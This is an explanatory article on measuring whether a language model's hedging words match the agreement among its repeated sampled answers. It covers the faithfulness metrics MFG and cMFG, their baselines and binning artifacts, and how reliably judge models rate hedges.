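# Whether a Language Model's Hedges Match Its Own Uncertainty

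## What does it mean for a hedge to match a model's own uncertainty?

A hedge, or epistemic marker, is a word or phrase that signals how sure a speaker is of a claim, such as "possibly", "I think" or even "I am certain". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to hedge from human text, and a user who reads "probably" will naturally take it as information about how much to rely on the answer. Unlike a person, a model can answer the same question twenty times with no memory of its earlier answers, so researchers can check the hedge against how often the answers conflict. A hedge matches the model's own uncertainty when the doubt it expresses roughly corresponds to how much the repeated answers disagree. "Uncertainty" here means a statistic about outputs and does not imply that a model feels doubt.

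### How a model arrives at an answer

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four words, with probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program picks one token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could give to a question, but a user sees only one of them.

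Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which is "all" in the textbook's example, so the same question always yields the same text. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so "the" turns up about one time in three. Jurafsky and Martin note that chatbots generally sample, because greedy text tends to be bland and repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable tokens. In their example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally probable. The number of samples that agree therefore depends on the temperature as well as the model, and almost any model will give the same answer nearly every time if the temperature is low enough.

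A greedily decoded answer reads the same whether the model had close alternatives or none. It may not even be the model's most probable answer. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), an introduction to neural networks, points out that the most probable first token can lead to an improbable sentence. Suppose a model writes a year in two pieces and gives "18" a probability of 0.55 and "19" a probability of 0.45. After "18", the most probable continuation is "71", at 0.4, while after "19" it is "02", at 0.9. Greedy decoding produces 1871, which has a probability of 0.22, although 1902 has a probability of about 0.41. Repeated sampling would show that the model gives 1902 more often.

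### One question, twenty answers

In an invented example, a user asks for the birth year of a minor engraver, and the model's greedy answer is 1871. A researcher then samples 20 more answers to the same question. Twelve give 1871, five give 1873 and three give 1868.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes two measures for each assertion, or single claim, in a response. The model's intrinsic confidence in an assertion is the share of its re-sampled answers that do not contradict it. If 12 out of 20 do not contradict it, the confidence is 0.6. The assertion's decisiveness is the probability of being true that a reader would assign it, judging only by its wording.

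The reply "She was born in 1871" leaves the reader close to certain, so its decisiveness is near 1, about 0.4 above the model's intrinsic confidence. "I think she was born in 1871, but I'm not sure" might lead the reader to a probability of about 0.6, which matches the confidence estimated from the samples, so the hedged reply is the faithful one. The formal score is one minus the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence.

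The flat reply hedges too little, but a model can also hedge too much. If all 20 samples had given 1871, "I think, but I'm not sure" would lead the reader to check an answer that the model gives every time. No fixed habit avoids both failures, because hedging more reduces the first and increases the second. A model that hedges everything will never sound too sure, but readers can't use its hedges to tell which answers it is less certain about.

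Counting agreement takes some care because answers can differ in wording but not in substance. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If each string counts separately, the entropy (a measure of spread that is zero when one answer has all the probability) is 0.94. It falls to 0.33 if the two Paris answers count as one. Yona and colleagues loosened the test further, asking only whether one answer contradicts the other. "Honolulu, Hawaii" and "Hawaii" differ in meaning, for example, but do not conflict as answers to where Barack Obama was born. Under this rule, "March 1871" and even "the early 1870s" support the engraver's 1871, so vague samples raise intrinsic confidence.

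### Confidence, wording and truth

Intrinsic confidence and decisiveness are both separate from correctness, which depends on the world, not on the samples or the phrasing. The table varies the engraver example to show how the three can differ independently. In every row, the model's answer is 1871.

| Samples that agree | Wording of the reply | True? | Does the wording match the samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
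| 20 of 20 | "She was born in 1871." | Yes | Yes |
| 20 of 20 | "She was born in 1871." | No | Yes: a consistent error, faithful and false |
| 20 of 20 | "I think 1871, but I'm not sure." | Yes | No: a needless hedge |
| 20 of 20 | "I think 1871, but I'm not sure." | No | No, though the hedge happens to warn the reader |
| 12 of 20 | "She was born in 1871." | Yes | No: a missing hedge on a guess that came off |
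| 12 of 20 | "I think 1871, but I'm not sure." | No | Yes: an error with a fair warning |

When a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, stating that answer confidently still matches the model's own uncertainty. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such errors "honest mistakes" and hold that only giving the model more knowledge can remove them. On their account, a faithful "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one. Whether users need a stronger assurance, that the answer is right, is disputed, since hedging a consistently wrong answer would be unfaithful but would serve the reader better than stating it confidently.

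Agreement among samples is still some evidence of truth. Researchers measure how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed in 2026, confidence signals drawn from models, including sampling-based ones, mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. Spontaneous hedges did much worse in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), where models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and the wording had an AUROC of only 0.56. The questions and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models have information about their own reliability that their wording does not convey. Because these hedging figures compare wording with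 correctness, they don't distinguish unhedged errors that a model would repeat every time from unhedged guesses.

### Where the idea came from

Earlier researchers wanted a model's wording to reflect whether its answer was correct. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020, journal version 2022), Mielke, Szlam and colleagues studied BlenderBot, a chatbot that got fewer than one in twenty trivia questions right but often sounded sure anyway. Of its confidently worded answers, 13.7% were correct. They trained a small network to predict from the chatbot's internal states whether an answer was right, and used the prediction to choose between confident and doubtful phrasing. The share of confident answers that were correct rose to 38.9% because the chatbot gave fewer confident answers. Out of 3,793 answers, the number that human raters judged confident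 fell from 1,062 to 72.

Two papers from 2022 asked models to state their confidence directly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to attach phrases such as "90% confidence" to its answers to arithmetic problems. They based the training labels on how often GPT-3 got that type of problem right, not on how certain it was of the particular answer. As they acknowledged, "10 × 10 = 100" could therefore get a low-confidence label, because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model.

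The standard in this work is accuracy calibration, meaning that of the answers given with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. Because it applies to groups of answers, a model can meet it even if its stated confidence isn't useful for judging any single answer. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Lin and colleagues had earlier noted that a model could also be calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person while misreporting its own internal state, though they thought this unlikely in GPT-3's case.

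Yona and colleagues built their 2024 proposal around that gap. Researchers were already sampling answers to estimate uncertainty, and Kuhn and colleagues, for instance, had judged their measure by how well it predicted correct answers. Yona and colleagues used the samples as the target for the wording itself, with no answer key. They gave two reasons. First, they imagined a model trained on conspiracy forums that might repeat a falsehood every time. A hedge fitted to accuracy would then misrepresent how firmly the model holds that claim. Second, a model can in principle access the spread of its own answers, but it may have no way to tell which of its claims are true.

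### Hedging without hedge words

A model can also convey doubt by changing what it claims. Yona and colleagues call phrases like "I think" explicit expressions of uncertainty, and count naming alternatives, as in "either x or y", as an implicit one. They tested only the explicit kind. Giving a less specific answer works similarly. Yona (2024) observes in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to when Barack Obama was born. A model unsure of the day can give only the year.

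In the engraver example, explicit hedging lowers decisiveness to match a confidence of 0.6, while implicit hedging raises the confidence by weakening the assertion. The same 17 of the 20 samples are consistent with both "She was born in the 1870s" and "She was born in 1871 or 1873", so either statement has an intrinsic confidence of 0.85 and can be made more decisively. All 20 samples are consistent with a range from 1868 to 1873.

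Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, argue that coarser answers have an advantage over hedge words. If a model gives Einstein's date of birth as "Probably March 10, 1879", the reader can't tell whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. If the sampled dates vary in day and month but all fall in 1879, the model can answer "1879", the part on which the samples agree. To prepare their training data, Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question and took the most specific value that at least 16 supported.

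Ellinger and Groh's scoring rule for dates gives less credit to less precise answers. A correct full date scores 1, a correct year about 0.54 and a correct decade about 0.36, while any wrong answer scores −1 and declining to answer scores 0. If the engraver's samples were right as often as they agree, naming 1871 would score slightly below zero on average and naming the 1870s about 0.16. But samples can agree on a wrong answer, so Ellinger and Groh use them to choose how specific an answer should be and use outside references to check whether it is true.

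### Missing knowledge and unclear questions

Sampled answers can also conflict because the question has more than one right answer. Two engravers may have shared a name, and a model that has both birth years in its training data could produce the same split of answers as one that is guessing. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) sets out the usual terms: epistemic uncertainty arises from a lack of knowledge, aleatoric uncertainty from variability in the task or the question. (Yona and colleagues had the two labels the other way round in 2024.)

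The same number of samples agree on the date of the first in-flight meal as on the release date of the first Harry Potter film, but the two answers need different hedges. For the meal, Yona and colleagues suggest "I'm not sure, but I think it was in 1908". For the film, where it is unclear which release the user means, they suggest "If you mean the global premiere date, the answer is 4 November 2001". They kept ambiguous questions out of their experiments as far as they could, so that disagreement among samples would indicate missing knowledge.

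One way to tell apart the causes of a model's uncertainty is to clarify the question and sample again. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sampled ten answers to each question, rewrote the high-uncertainty questions to remove ambiguity, and sampled ten more. A sharp drop in disagreement suggested that the question's ambiguity had caused the uncertainty. Disagreement fell most for questions the method had already classified as ambiguous and least for those where it had attributed the uncertainty to gaps in knowledge.

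Models seldom make this distinction unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models stated which reading they had assumed, or noted that context was missing, in only 27 of the 471 answers they gave to underspecified questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions, compared with 22.3% of their wrong answers to fully specified ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

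## How is the match between wording and sampled answers scored?

Researchers usually estimate both decisiveness and intrinsic confidence with a judge model, a second language model that reads and rates text. Yona and colleagues developed the procedure in 2024 for short factual questions. Later researchers kept the main steps but changed some details, and a few of these changes can affect a model's score as much as its hedging does.

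### Scoring one reply

Yona and colleagues scored each model's greedy answer. They gave it to the judge, Google's Gemini Ultra, with the question and a few worked examples, and asked for the assertion without its hedges and a rating of its decisiveness. From "I think she was born in 1871, but I'm not sure", the judge should extract "She was born in 1871" and might return a rating of 0.6. The rating estimates

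decisiveness(A) = Pr(A is true | the reply and the question),

as judged from the wording alone.

They then sampled 20 more answers from the model, extracted the assertion from each, and asked the judge whether it contradicted A. Because the hedges are gone by this point, "Probably 1873" counts against 1871 just as "1873" does. The model's confidence is

confidence(A) = 1 − (samples that contradict A) / (samples drawn).

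For the engraver's 1871 this is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. For a reply with n assertions,

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness(A) − confidence(A)|,

where the sum runs over the assertions.

The table applies the formula to three wordings of the engraver answer. The decisiveness values for the two hedges come from a 2023 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, which asked people what probability such phrases convey. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists the average responses, including 0.69 for "probably" and 0.22 for "we doubt".

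| Reply | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She was born in 1871." | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "She was probably born in 1871." | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| "We doubt she was born in 1871." | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The flat statement and the expression of doubt score almost the same, although they would mislead a reader in opposite directions. The formula uses only the size of the gap between decisiveness and confidence, not its sign, so a faithfulness score alone can't show whether a model hedges too little or too much. To find out, researchers have to look at average decisiveness and average confidence separately.

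Averaging over assertions can also hide a bad guess. Suppose the reply is "She was an engraver, worked in Paris and was born in 1871", and every sample agrees on the first two claims. Their gaps are zero, the gap for the birth year is still 0.4, and the reply scores 1 − 0.4/3 = 0.87. The two safe claims raise the score, although the birth year is still an unhedged guess.

Longer replies are harder to compare, because two samples seldom make the same claims in the same order. Liu and colleagues therefore had their judge compare each assertion with the whole text of each sampled reply. They scored "consistent" as 0, "inconsistent" as 1 and anything unclear as 0.5, then subtracted the average from 1 to get the model's confidence. If the judge could not decide about two of the eight conflicting engraver samples, the confidence would be 0.65 instead of 0.6.

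Another option is to count matches instead of measuring gaps. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of sentences whose stated confidence lies within a fixed distance of the intrinsic confidence. With a tolerance of 0.1, only "probably" would pass among the three wordings in the table above. The paper also notes that measures of faithfulness do not penalize a model for repeating the same hedge.

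### Why a plain average misleads

The simplest score for a whole set of questions is the average faithfulness of the replies, which Yona and colleagues call mean faithful generation, or MFG. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so the gap for each answer is 1 minus the confidence. The faithfulness of each answer then equals the confidence, and the model's MFG equals its average confidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, the highest average confidence that Yona and colleagues measured was about 0.8, so a model with that confidence could score about 0.8 without hedging.

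They therefore proposed conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, which asks how faithful a model's replies would be if its confidence were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1:

cMFG = the average, over v drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, of the mean faithfulness of replies with confidence v.

Few replies will have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them by confidence into ten bins, take the mean faithfulness in each bin and average the ten means. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) put confidences from 0 to 0.1 inclusive in the first bin, those above 0.1 and up to 0.2 in the second, and so on. A reply with several assertions goes into the bin for their average confidence.

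The next table shows the difference for two invented models, using five bins instead of ten to keep it short. Model A never hedges, and its sampled answers usually agree. Model B gets harder questions and hedges more when its samples disagree more, but not enough to match the disagreement.

| Confidence | A: replies | A: faithfulness | B: replies | B: decisiveness | B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
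| 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.7 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| MFG | | 0.83 | | | 0.78 |
| cMFG | | 0.50 | | | 0.78 |

The plain average ranks A first because flat wording happens to fit 80 of its 100 replies. Under cMFG, A's score drops to 0.50 and B's stays at 0.78.

The correction depends on bins of equal width. If each bin held the same number of replies, the average of the bin means would equal the plain average, and the correction would have no effect. Yona and colleagues wrote "equally-sized bins" in 2024, which could mean either kind, but specified equal-width bins in 2026.

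Both averages are useful. MFG describes how well the wording of a typical reply matches the model's confidence on a particular set of questions, which is close to what a user would experience. Someone who asks model A mostly easy questions would seldom see one of its unhedged guesses. cMFG is better for comparing models, since it measures how well each one adapts its wording across the full range of confidence, including levels that may seldom arise in use.

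### What does a score of 0.5 mean?

Researchers compare cMFG scores to a baseline of 0.5. Yona and colleagues justified this baseline in 2024 with two strategies that ignore the model's confidence: always answering decisively and answering at a random level of decisiveness. Eikema and colleagues call 0.5 the worst case, in which decisiveness and confidence are uncorrelated. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) and the 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 as the score when the two are completely unrelated.

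The definition of cMFG is enough to check this. Suppose confidence is uniform from 0 to 1, as cMFG assumes, and a model words every answer with the same decisiveness c. For confidences below c, the gap shrinks steadily from c to 0, which contributes c²/2 to the average. For confidences above c, it grows from 0 to 1 − c and contributes (1 − c)²/2. The score is therefore

1 − (c² + (1 − c)²)/2.

The result is 0.5 when c is 1, as claimed, but 0.75 when c is 0.5. A model therefore scores 0.75 if it attaches "the chances are about even" to every answer, including those it would repeat twenty times out of twenty. A model that attaches "probably" to every answer scores 0.71.

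If the level of decisiveness is random, with every level equally likely, the score is about 0.67, because the average distance between two random points on a line of length 1 is 1/3. Random decisiveness gives 0.5 only if the model flips a coin between complete certainty and complete denial. The table adds a few other strategies. Its last column gives the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which is 1 when both put the answers in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

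| How the model words its answers | cMFG | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Certain every time | 0.50 | Undefined |
| "Probably" every time | 0.71 | Undefined |
| "About even" every time | 0.75 | Undefined |
| Any decisiveness from 0 to 1, at random | 0.67 | 0 |
| A coin flip between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Backwards: decisiveness is 1 − confidence | 0.50 | −1 |
| In the right order, but always between 0.9 and 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
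| Exactly matched to confidence | 1.00 | 1 |

Wording that ignores confidence scores between 0.5 and 0.75, because any such strategy is a mixture of constant levels of decisiveness, and each constant level scores in that range. Wording that varies with confidence in the wrong direction can score lower. The worst possible wording, which is certain whenever confidence is below one half and denies the answer whenever it is above, scores 0.25. Eikema and colleagues describe 0 as the score for decisiveness that is inverted with respect to confidence, but a simple inversion scores 0.5.

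A model that hedges every answer equally can score up to 0.25 higher on cMFG than one that never hedges, even though its hedges don't show which answers are guesses. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 is therefore not enough to show that a model's hedges match its uncertainty. The highest cMFG that Yona and colleagues reported in 2024 was 0.70, and a model could reach about that by saying "probably" every time. The models they tested did not do this, since their plots show both hedged and unhedged answers.

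A model that never hedges can score slightly above 0.5. With 20 samples, confidence can take only 21 values. Two of these, 0.15 and 0.20, fall in the second bin under the edges that Eikema and colleagues use, and their average is 0.175 instead of the bin's midpoint, 0.15. If the possible values in each bin are equally common, a model that never hedges will score 0.52. Yona and colleagues found scores of 0.52 to 0.54 on PopQA for models with no instruction to hedge. These are about what a model would score without hedging at all, so they are not a small sign of faithfulness.

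High cMFG scores are also hard to reach with ordinary hedges. Answers with confidence below 0.5 carry half the weight in cMFG, and to match that confidence a model has to describe its own answer as more likely wrong than right. Eikema and colleagues pair confidences of 0.2 to 0.3 with "unlikely" and those of 0.1 or less with "impossible". If the 20 sampled answers about the engraver each gave a different year, one of them 1871, a model that answered 1871 would have to call it impossible under this scheme. Someone with no idea of the date would more naturally say "this is a guess". A model that matched its confidence perfectly above 0.5 but never used a hedge weaker than "about even" would score 0.875.

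### Are the hedges on the right answers?

Moderate hedging raises cMFG by itself, so a separate check is needed to show whether a model hedges more on the answers it is less sure of. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues therefore report Spearman's rank correlation alongside cMFG. It measures how well the ranking of answers by confidence agrees with their ranking by decisiveness. If a model hedges every answer identically, the answers all tie on decisiveness and the correlation is undefined, which makes the problem obvious.

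In the main results of *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues correlate a model's average decisiveness with its average confidence across datasets. A positive correlation means that the model words its answers more firmly on datasets where it is more confident. It doesn't show whether, within one dataset, the model hedges on the answers it is less confident in, which is what a user with a single question needs to know. Testing that requires a correlation across individual answers.

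Rank correlation has the opposite weakness to cMFG, because it ignores how large the differences in wording are. In the table above, a model whose decisiveness rises from 0.9 to 1 as its confidence rises from 0 to 1 has a perfect correlation of 1, even though all of its answers would sound nearly certain to a reader and its cMFG is only 0.55. The model's wording contains usable information, but on far too narrow a scale. A fixed translation from its phrases to wider ones could repair this, but could not help a model that says "probably" every time.

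A shuffle test estimates how much of a model's cMFG score comes from putting hedges in the right places. A researcher keeps the model's answers and confidences fixed, randomly reassigns the decisiveness ratings among the answers, and recomputes cMFG. The average over many shuffles is the score the same hedges would earn if the model had placed them without regard to its confidence. Subtracting this average from the real score gives the part due to placement. The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real arrangement estimates how often chance alone would produce such a score.

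Model B from the earlier table has a cMFG of 0.78, which is 0.28 above the usual baseline of 0.50. Randomly reassigning its decisiveness ratings (0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8) across the five confidence levels still gives an average score of 0.71. So 0.21 of the gain comes from using moderately decisive wording at all, and only 0.07 comes from hedging more where the samples disagree more. Model A never hedges, so shuffling its ratings leaves its score at 0.50.

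The shuffled score is a better baseline than 0.5 because it adjusts to each model. If one prompt makes a model hedge twice as often as another, the baseline moves too, so the comparison between prompts no longer depends on how much hedging each one produced. The shuffled score should be reported alongside the ordinary score, because a model gains nothing over its shuffled score for getting its overall level of certainty right. For example, if two chatbots' answers each agree only about 70% of the time, one that says "probably" about everything serves readers better than one that is always certain, but neither would beat its shuffled score.

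### Thin and empty bins

Giving every bin the same weight makes cMFG sensitive to a few replies. Model A has two replies at confidence 0.1 and 80 at 0.9, so each reply in the lowest bin counts 40 times as much as one in the highest. If the judge misread one of those two flat replies as strongly doubtful and rated its decisiveness at 0.1, the bin's mean would rise from 0.1 to 0.55 and the model's cMFG from 0.50 to 0.59. The same error, one in 100 replies, would raise the plain average by less than 0.01.

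Some bins may have no replies, and the definition of cMFG doesn't specify how to score them, so the same replies can get very different scores. If a model never hedges and all its answers have a confidence of 0.95, nine of the ten bins are empty. The model scores 0.95 if the researcher leaves out the empty bins, 0.095 if they count as 0, and 0.545 if they count as 0.5.

A result in *MetaFaith* suggests that this happens in practice. One of its ten datasets is HaluEval, in which a model sees a question with a proposed answer and judges whether the answer contains a hallucination. Without an instruction to hedge, GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both had a cMFG of 0.00 on it. With each of four instructions to hedge, Gemini still scored 0.00, while GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.10 with two of them and 0.00 with the other two. Most of the other models in the study scored between 0.4 and 0.65 on the same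 dataset.

If each reply contains a single assertion and all ten bins are filled, cMFG can't be 0.00. At a confidence of 0.5, for instance, no wording can be more than 0.5 away, so the middle bins always contribute something, and the lowest possible score is about 0.2. Filling empty bins with 0.5 would also rule out 0.00. Liu and colleagues define cMFG with ten bins and exclude replies that give no answer, but they give no rule for empty bins. If they skipped those bins or counted them as 0, a score of 0.00 would still mean that practically every reply either flatly stated something that none of the samples supported or completely denied something that all of them supported. That would be strange on a question with two possible answers, since the greedy answer is normally one that the samples often repeat.

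The 0.10 score is more likely an artifact of the scoring than evidence of a total failure to hedge. A model would get 0.10 if all its answers were unhedged and fully consistent and empty bins counted as 0, because one bin would score 1 and the other nine would score 0. Other very low scores in the study may have the same cause. Without an instruction to hedge, OLMo2-7B-Instruct scored 0.08 on a set of math word problems, and Tulu3-70B scored 0.13 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Both scores are below the minimum possible when all ten bins are filled.

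Such values affect the study's averages. Without hedging instructions, GPT-4o-Mini's cMFG averages 0.45 over the ten datasets, which looks worse than the baseline, but leaving out HaluEval raises the average to 0.50. Leaving it out also raises Gemini 2.0 Flash's average with the best instruction for each dataset from 0.61 to 0.67.

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Gani, Meskin and colleagues found the same problem in models that write long chains of reasoning. The average confidence of a chain often stays within a narrow range, and they note that empty or sparse bins make cMFG unstable or dependent on ad hoc rules. Their alternative, cMFG*, covers only the range of confidence the model uses. It sorts the replies by confidence, divides them into groups of equal size and weights each group by the width of the range it spans. A group covering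 confidences from 0.60 to 0.75 counts three times as much as one covering 0.85 to 0.90. Without the weights, the average over equal-sized groups would equal MFG.

cMFG* removes the need for a rule about empty bins, but it also moves the baseline. If a model's confidence runs only from 0.6 to 0.9, flat wording scores 0.75 on cMFG*, and a constant hedge with a decisiveness of 0.75 scores about 0.93. A cMFG* of 0.75 may therefore mean no more than a cMFG of 0.5 does, and results on the two measures are not comparable. Shuffling the hedges works with either measure, because the shuffled replies keep the same range of confidence.

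### Replies that give no answer

When a model declines to answer or says only that it doesn't know, its reply contains no assertion whose decisiveness or confidence could be scored. Yona and colleagues left these replies out of their scores, as did Liu and colleagues in *MetaFaith*. In Yona and colleagues' 2024 experiments, models declined about 1% of questions under the plain instruction, 3% when asked to be as specific as their knowledge allowed, 10% when asked to hedge, and 8% when asked to hedge and given examples. Refusals stayed at or below 5% in all the settings Liu and colleagues tested.

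Leaving out refusals makes sense for a measure of wording, but it can raise a score even when the model words its remaining answers the same way. Suppose model A, which never hedges, starts refusing the five questions on which its confidence is 0.3 or less. The two lowest bins are then empty, and if the researcher skips them, the model's cMFG rises from 0.50 to 0.70. Refusing may well be the right response to those questions, but the gain doesn't reflect any change in hedging. Because an instruction to hedge also tends to produce refusals, scores with and without the instruction cover somewhat different sets of questions. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the two versions only on questions that both answered, and by reporting the refusal rate next to the score.

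The judge can't always tell a very doubtful answer from a refusal. Liu and colleagues give an example of low decisiveness with high confidence in which GPT-4o-Mini, asked who wrote *The New Troy*, replied that the author was uncertain and that the title might refer to various works. Nearly all of its 20 sampled replies also said that the author was uncertain or unknown. The judge treated the uncertainty as the assertion and found that the samples agreed with it, so the reply got a confidence of 1.0, a decisiveness of 0.35 and therefore a faithfulness of 0.35. But the model was not sure of any author, and its reply reflected that. If the judge had classed the reply as a refusal, it would not have been scored.

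## How reliable are the measurements of wording and of confidence?

Judge models are very good at detecting whether two short answers conflict. They are less reliable at rating how sure an answer sounds, and people disagree about that too. Confidence measurements depend heavily on how researchers draw the samples and what they count as agreement.

### Rating a single hedged answer

The prompt that Yona and colleagues gave their judge includes four worked examples, all about the same television series. A claim that begins with "I think" gets a score of 0.8, a more doubtful version gets 0.6, and an answer that offers two alternatives gets 0.5 for each, the lowest score in any of the examples.

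To check the ratings, they rewrote 100 model answers to include a phrase such as "highly likely". They then compared the judge's average rating for each phrase with people's responses in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey, and found general agreement. But faithfulness scores use the individual ratings, which can be scattered even when their average looks right.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues ran a stricter test. They added hedges from the survey to 300 answers and correlated the judge's rating of each answer with the survey's average for its hedge. Of the seven judge models and several prompts they tried, Gemini 2.0 Flash with their own prompt did best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.665 (1 means the ratings rise in a straight line with the survey averages, and 0 means there is no linear relation). Yona and colleagues' set-up reached only 0.210, and its rank correlation was 0.063, so it hardly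 put the hedges in the right order.

The seven judges did not include Gemini Ultra, which Yona and colleagues had used, so the low figure may be partly due to their prompt working poorly with other models. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues chose the best combination of judge and prompt using the same data on which they report its performance. Their prompt also gives the judge some of the answers. It includes a rating of 0.689 for "probably", which is the survey's own average, and states which of several other hedges is stronger. Even with this help, the survey averages account for less than half of the variation in the judge's ratings (0.665² is 0.44).

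The same judge and prompt looked much better in a later check. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* used 110 sentences for each of 16 phrases, and the judge's average fell within the middle half of the human responses for 13 of the phrases. The other three averages were too high by 0.03 to 0.05.

The two results are hard to reconcile. With averages that accurate and an even mix of the 16 phrases, the correlation would be about 0.62 if the judge's ratings were as scattered as possible, with every sentence rated either 0 or 1. A correlation of 0.665 would therefore require almost that much scatter. A different mix of hedges in the 300 answers may explain part of the discrepancy, since a correlation falls when the hedges cover a narrower range. In any case, the later check supports the judge's average for each phrase more firmly than its rating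 of any one answer.

Liu and colleagues also asked the judge to rate how assertive a statement is, which differs slightly from the probability it conveys. They adapted their prompt from earlier work on longer texts. The two scales roughly agree for mild hedges, but "There is almost no chance that she was born in 1871" is assertive and should lead a reader to give 1871 a probability near zero. The prompt's worked examples steer the judge towards the probability scale by rating "little chance" at 0.129.

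### Rating longer texts

The longer texts came from Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*. They drew 800 from five sources: human and model arguments from a persuasion study, newspaper comments, posts from a Reddit debating forum, a small Llama model's arguments about political claims, and scientific writing. Three expert coders and eleven others rated the texts for assertiveness. An individual coder's ratings typically correlated with the average at about 0.7.

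On these texts, Liu and colleagues' judge had a Pearson correlation of 0.680 with the average human rating, so it agreed with the average about as well as one more coder would. A much higher correlation would be hard to interpret given how much the coders differed. Liu and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 0.635, but this adds no information because it is for standardized ratings, which are rescaled to have the same average and spread. For such ratings, the error equals 2 × (1 − 0.68), or 0.64. A judge that rated every text 0.2 too high would have the same correlation and error, but its faithfulness scores would be wrong.

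When the 2026 study compared eight models as judges on the 800 texts, Gemini 2.0 Flash still came first, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Flash (0.617) and GPT-5 (0.554). Changing the prompt made little difference. Since results varied by judge, two studies that use different judges may give the same hedged replies different scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues had collected the ratings to build their own judge. They compared several systems, including a random forest (a simple classifier) that used hedging words, a small language model, and GPT-4o with and without extra training on the ratings. They report that their method more than halved the error of earlier ones. They then used a set of 12,800 political statements that the website PolitiFact had checked to compare how assertive a model's explanations sounded with its internal certainty about the statements.

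GPT-4o's assertiveness scores closely matched human perceptions but were barely related to internal certainty. When certainty was low, the explanations were still far too assertive. Errors by a judge tend to weaken correlations, but they cannot fully explain this result, because human ratings of assertiveness were also only weakly related to internal certainty. The finding covers only one kind of task, in which a model argues for a verdict on a political claim.

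### Readers disagree about the same hedge

Even a perfect judge could only estimate how a typical reader would interpret a hedge. The table gives the median response for some of the survey's phrases, the range containing the middle half of responses, and the judge's average from the 2026 check.

| Phrase | Median response | Middle half of responses | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.93 |
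| "We believe" | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.75 |
| "Probably" | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.68 |
| "About even" | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.55 |
| "Probably not" | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.33 |
| "Improbable" | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.12 |

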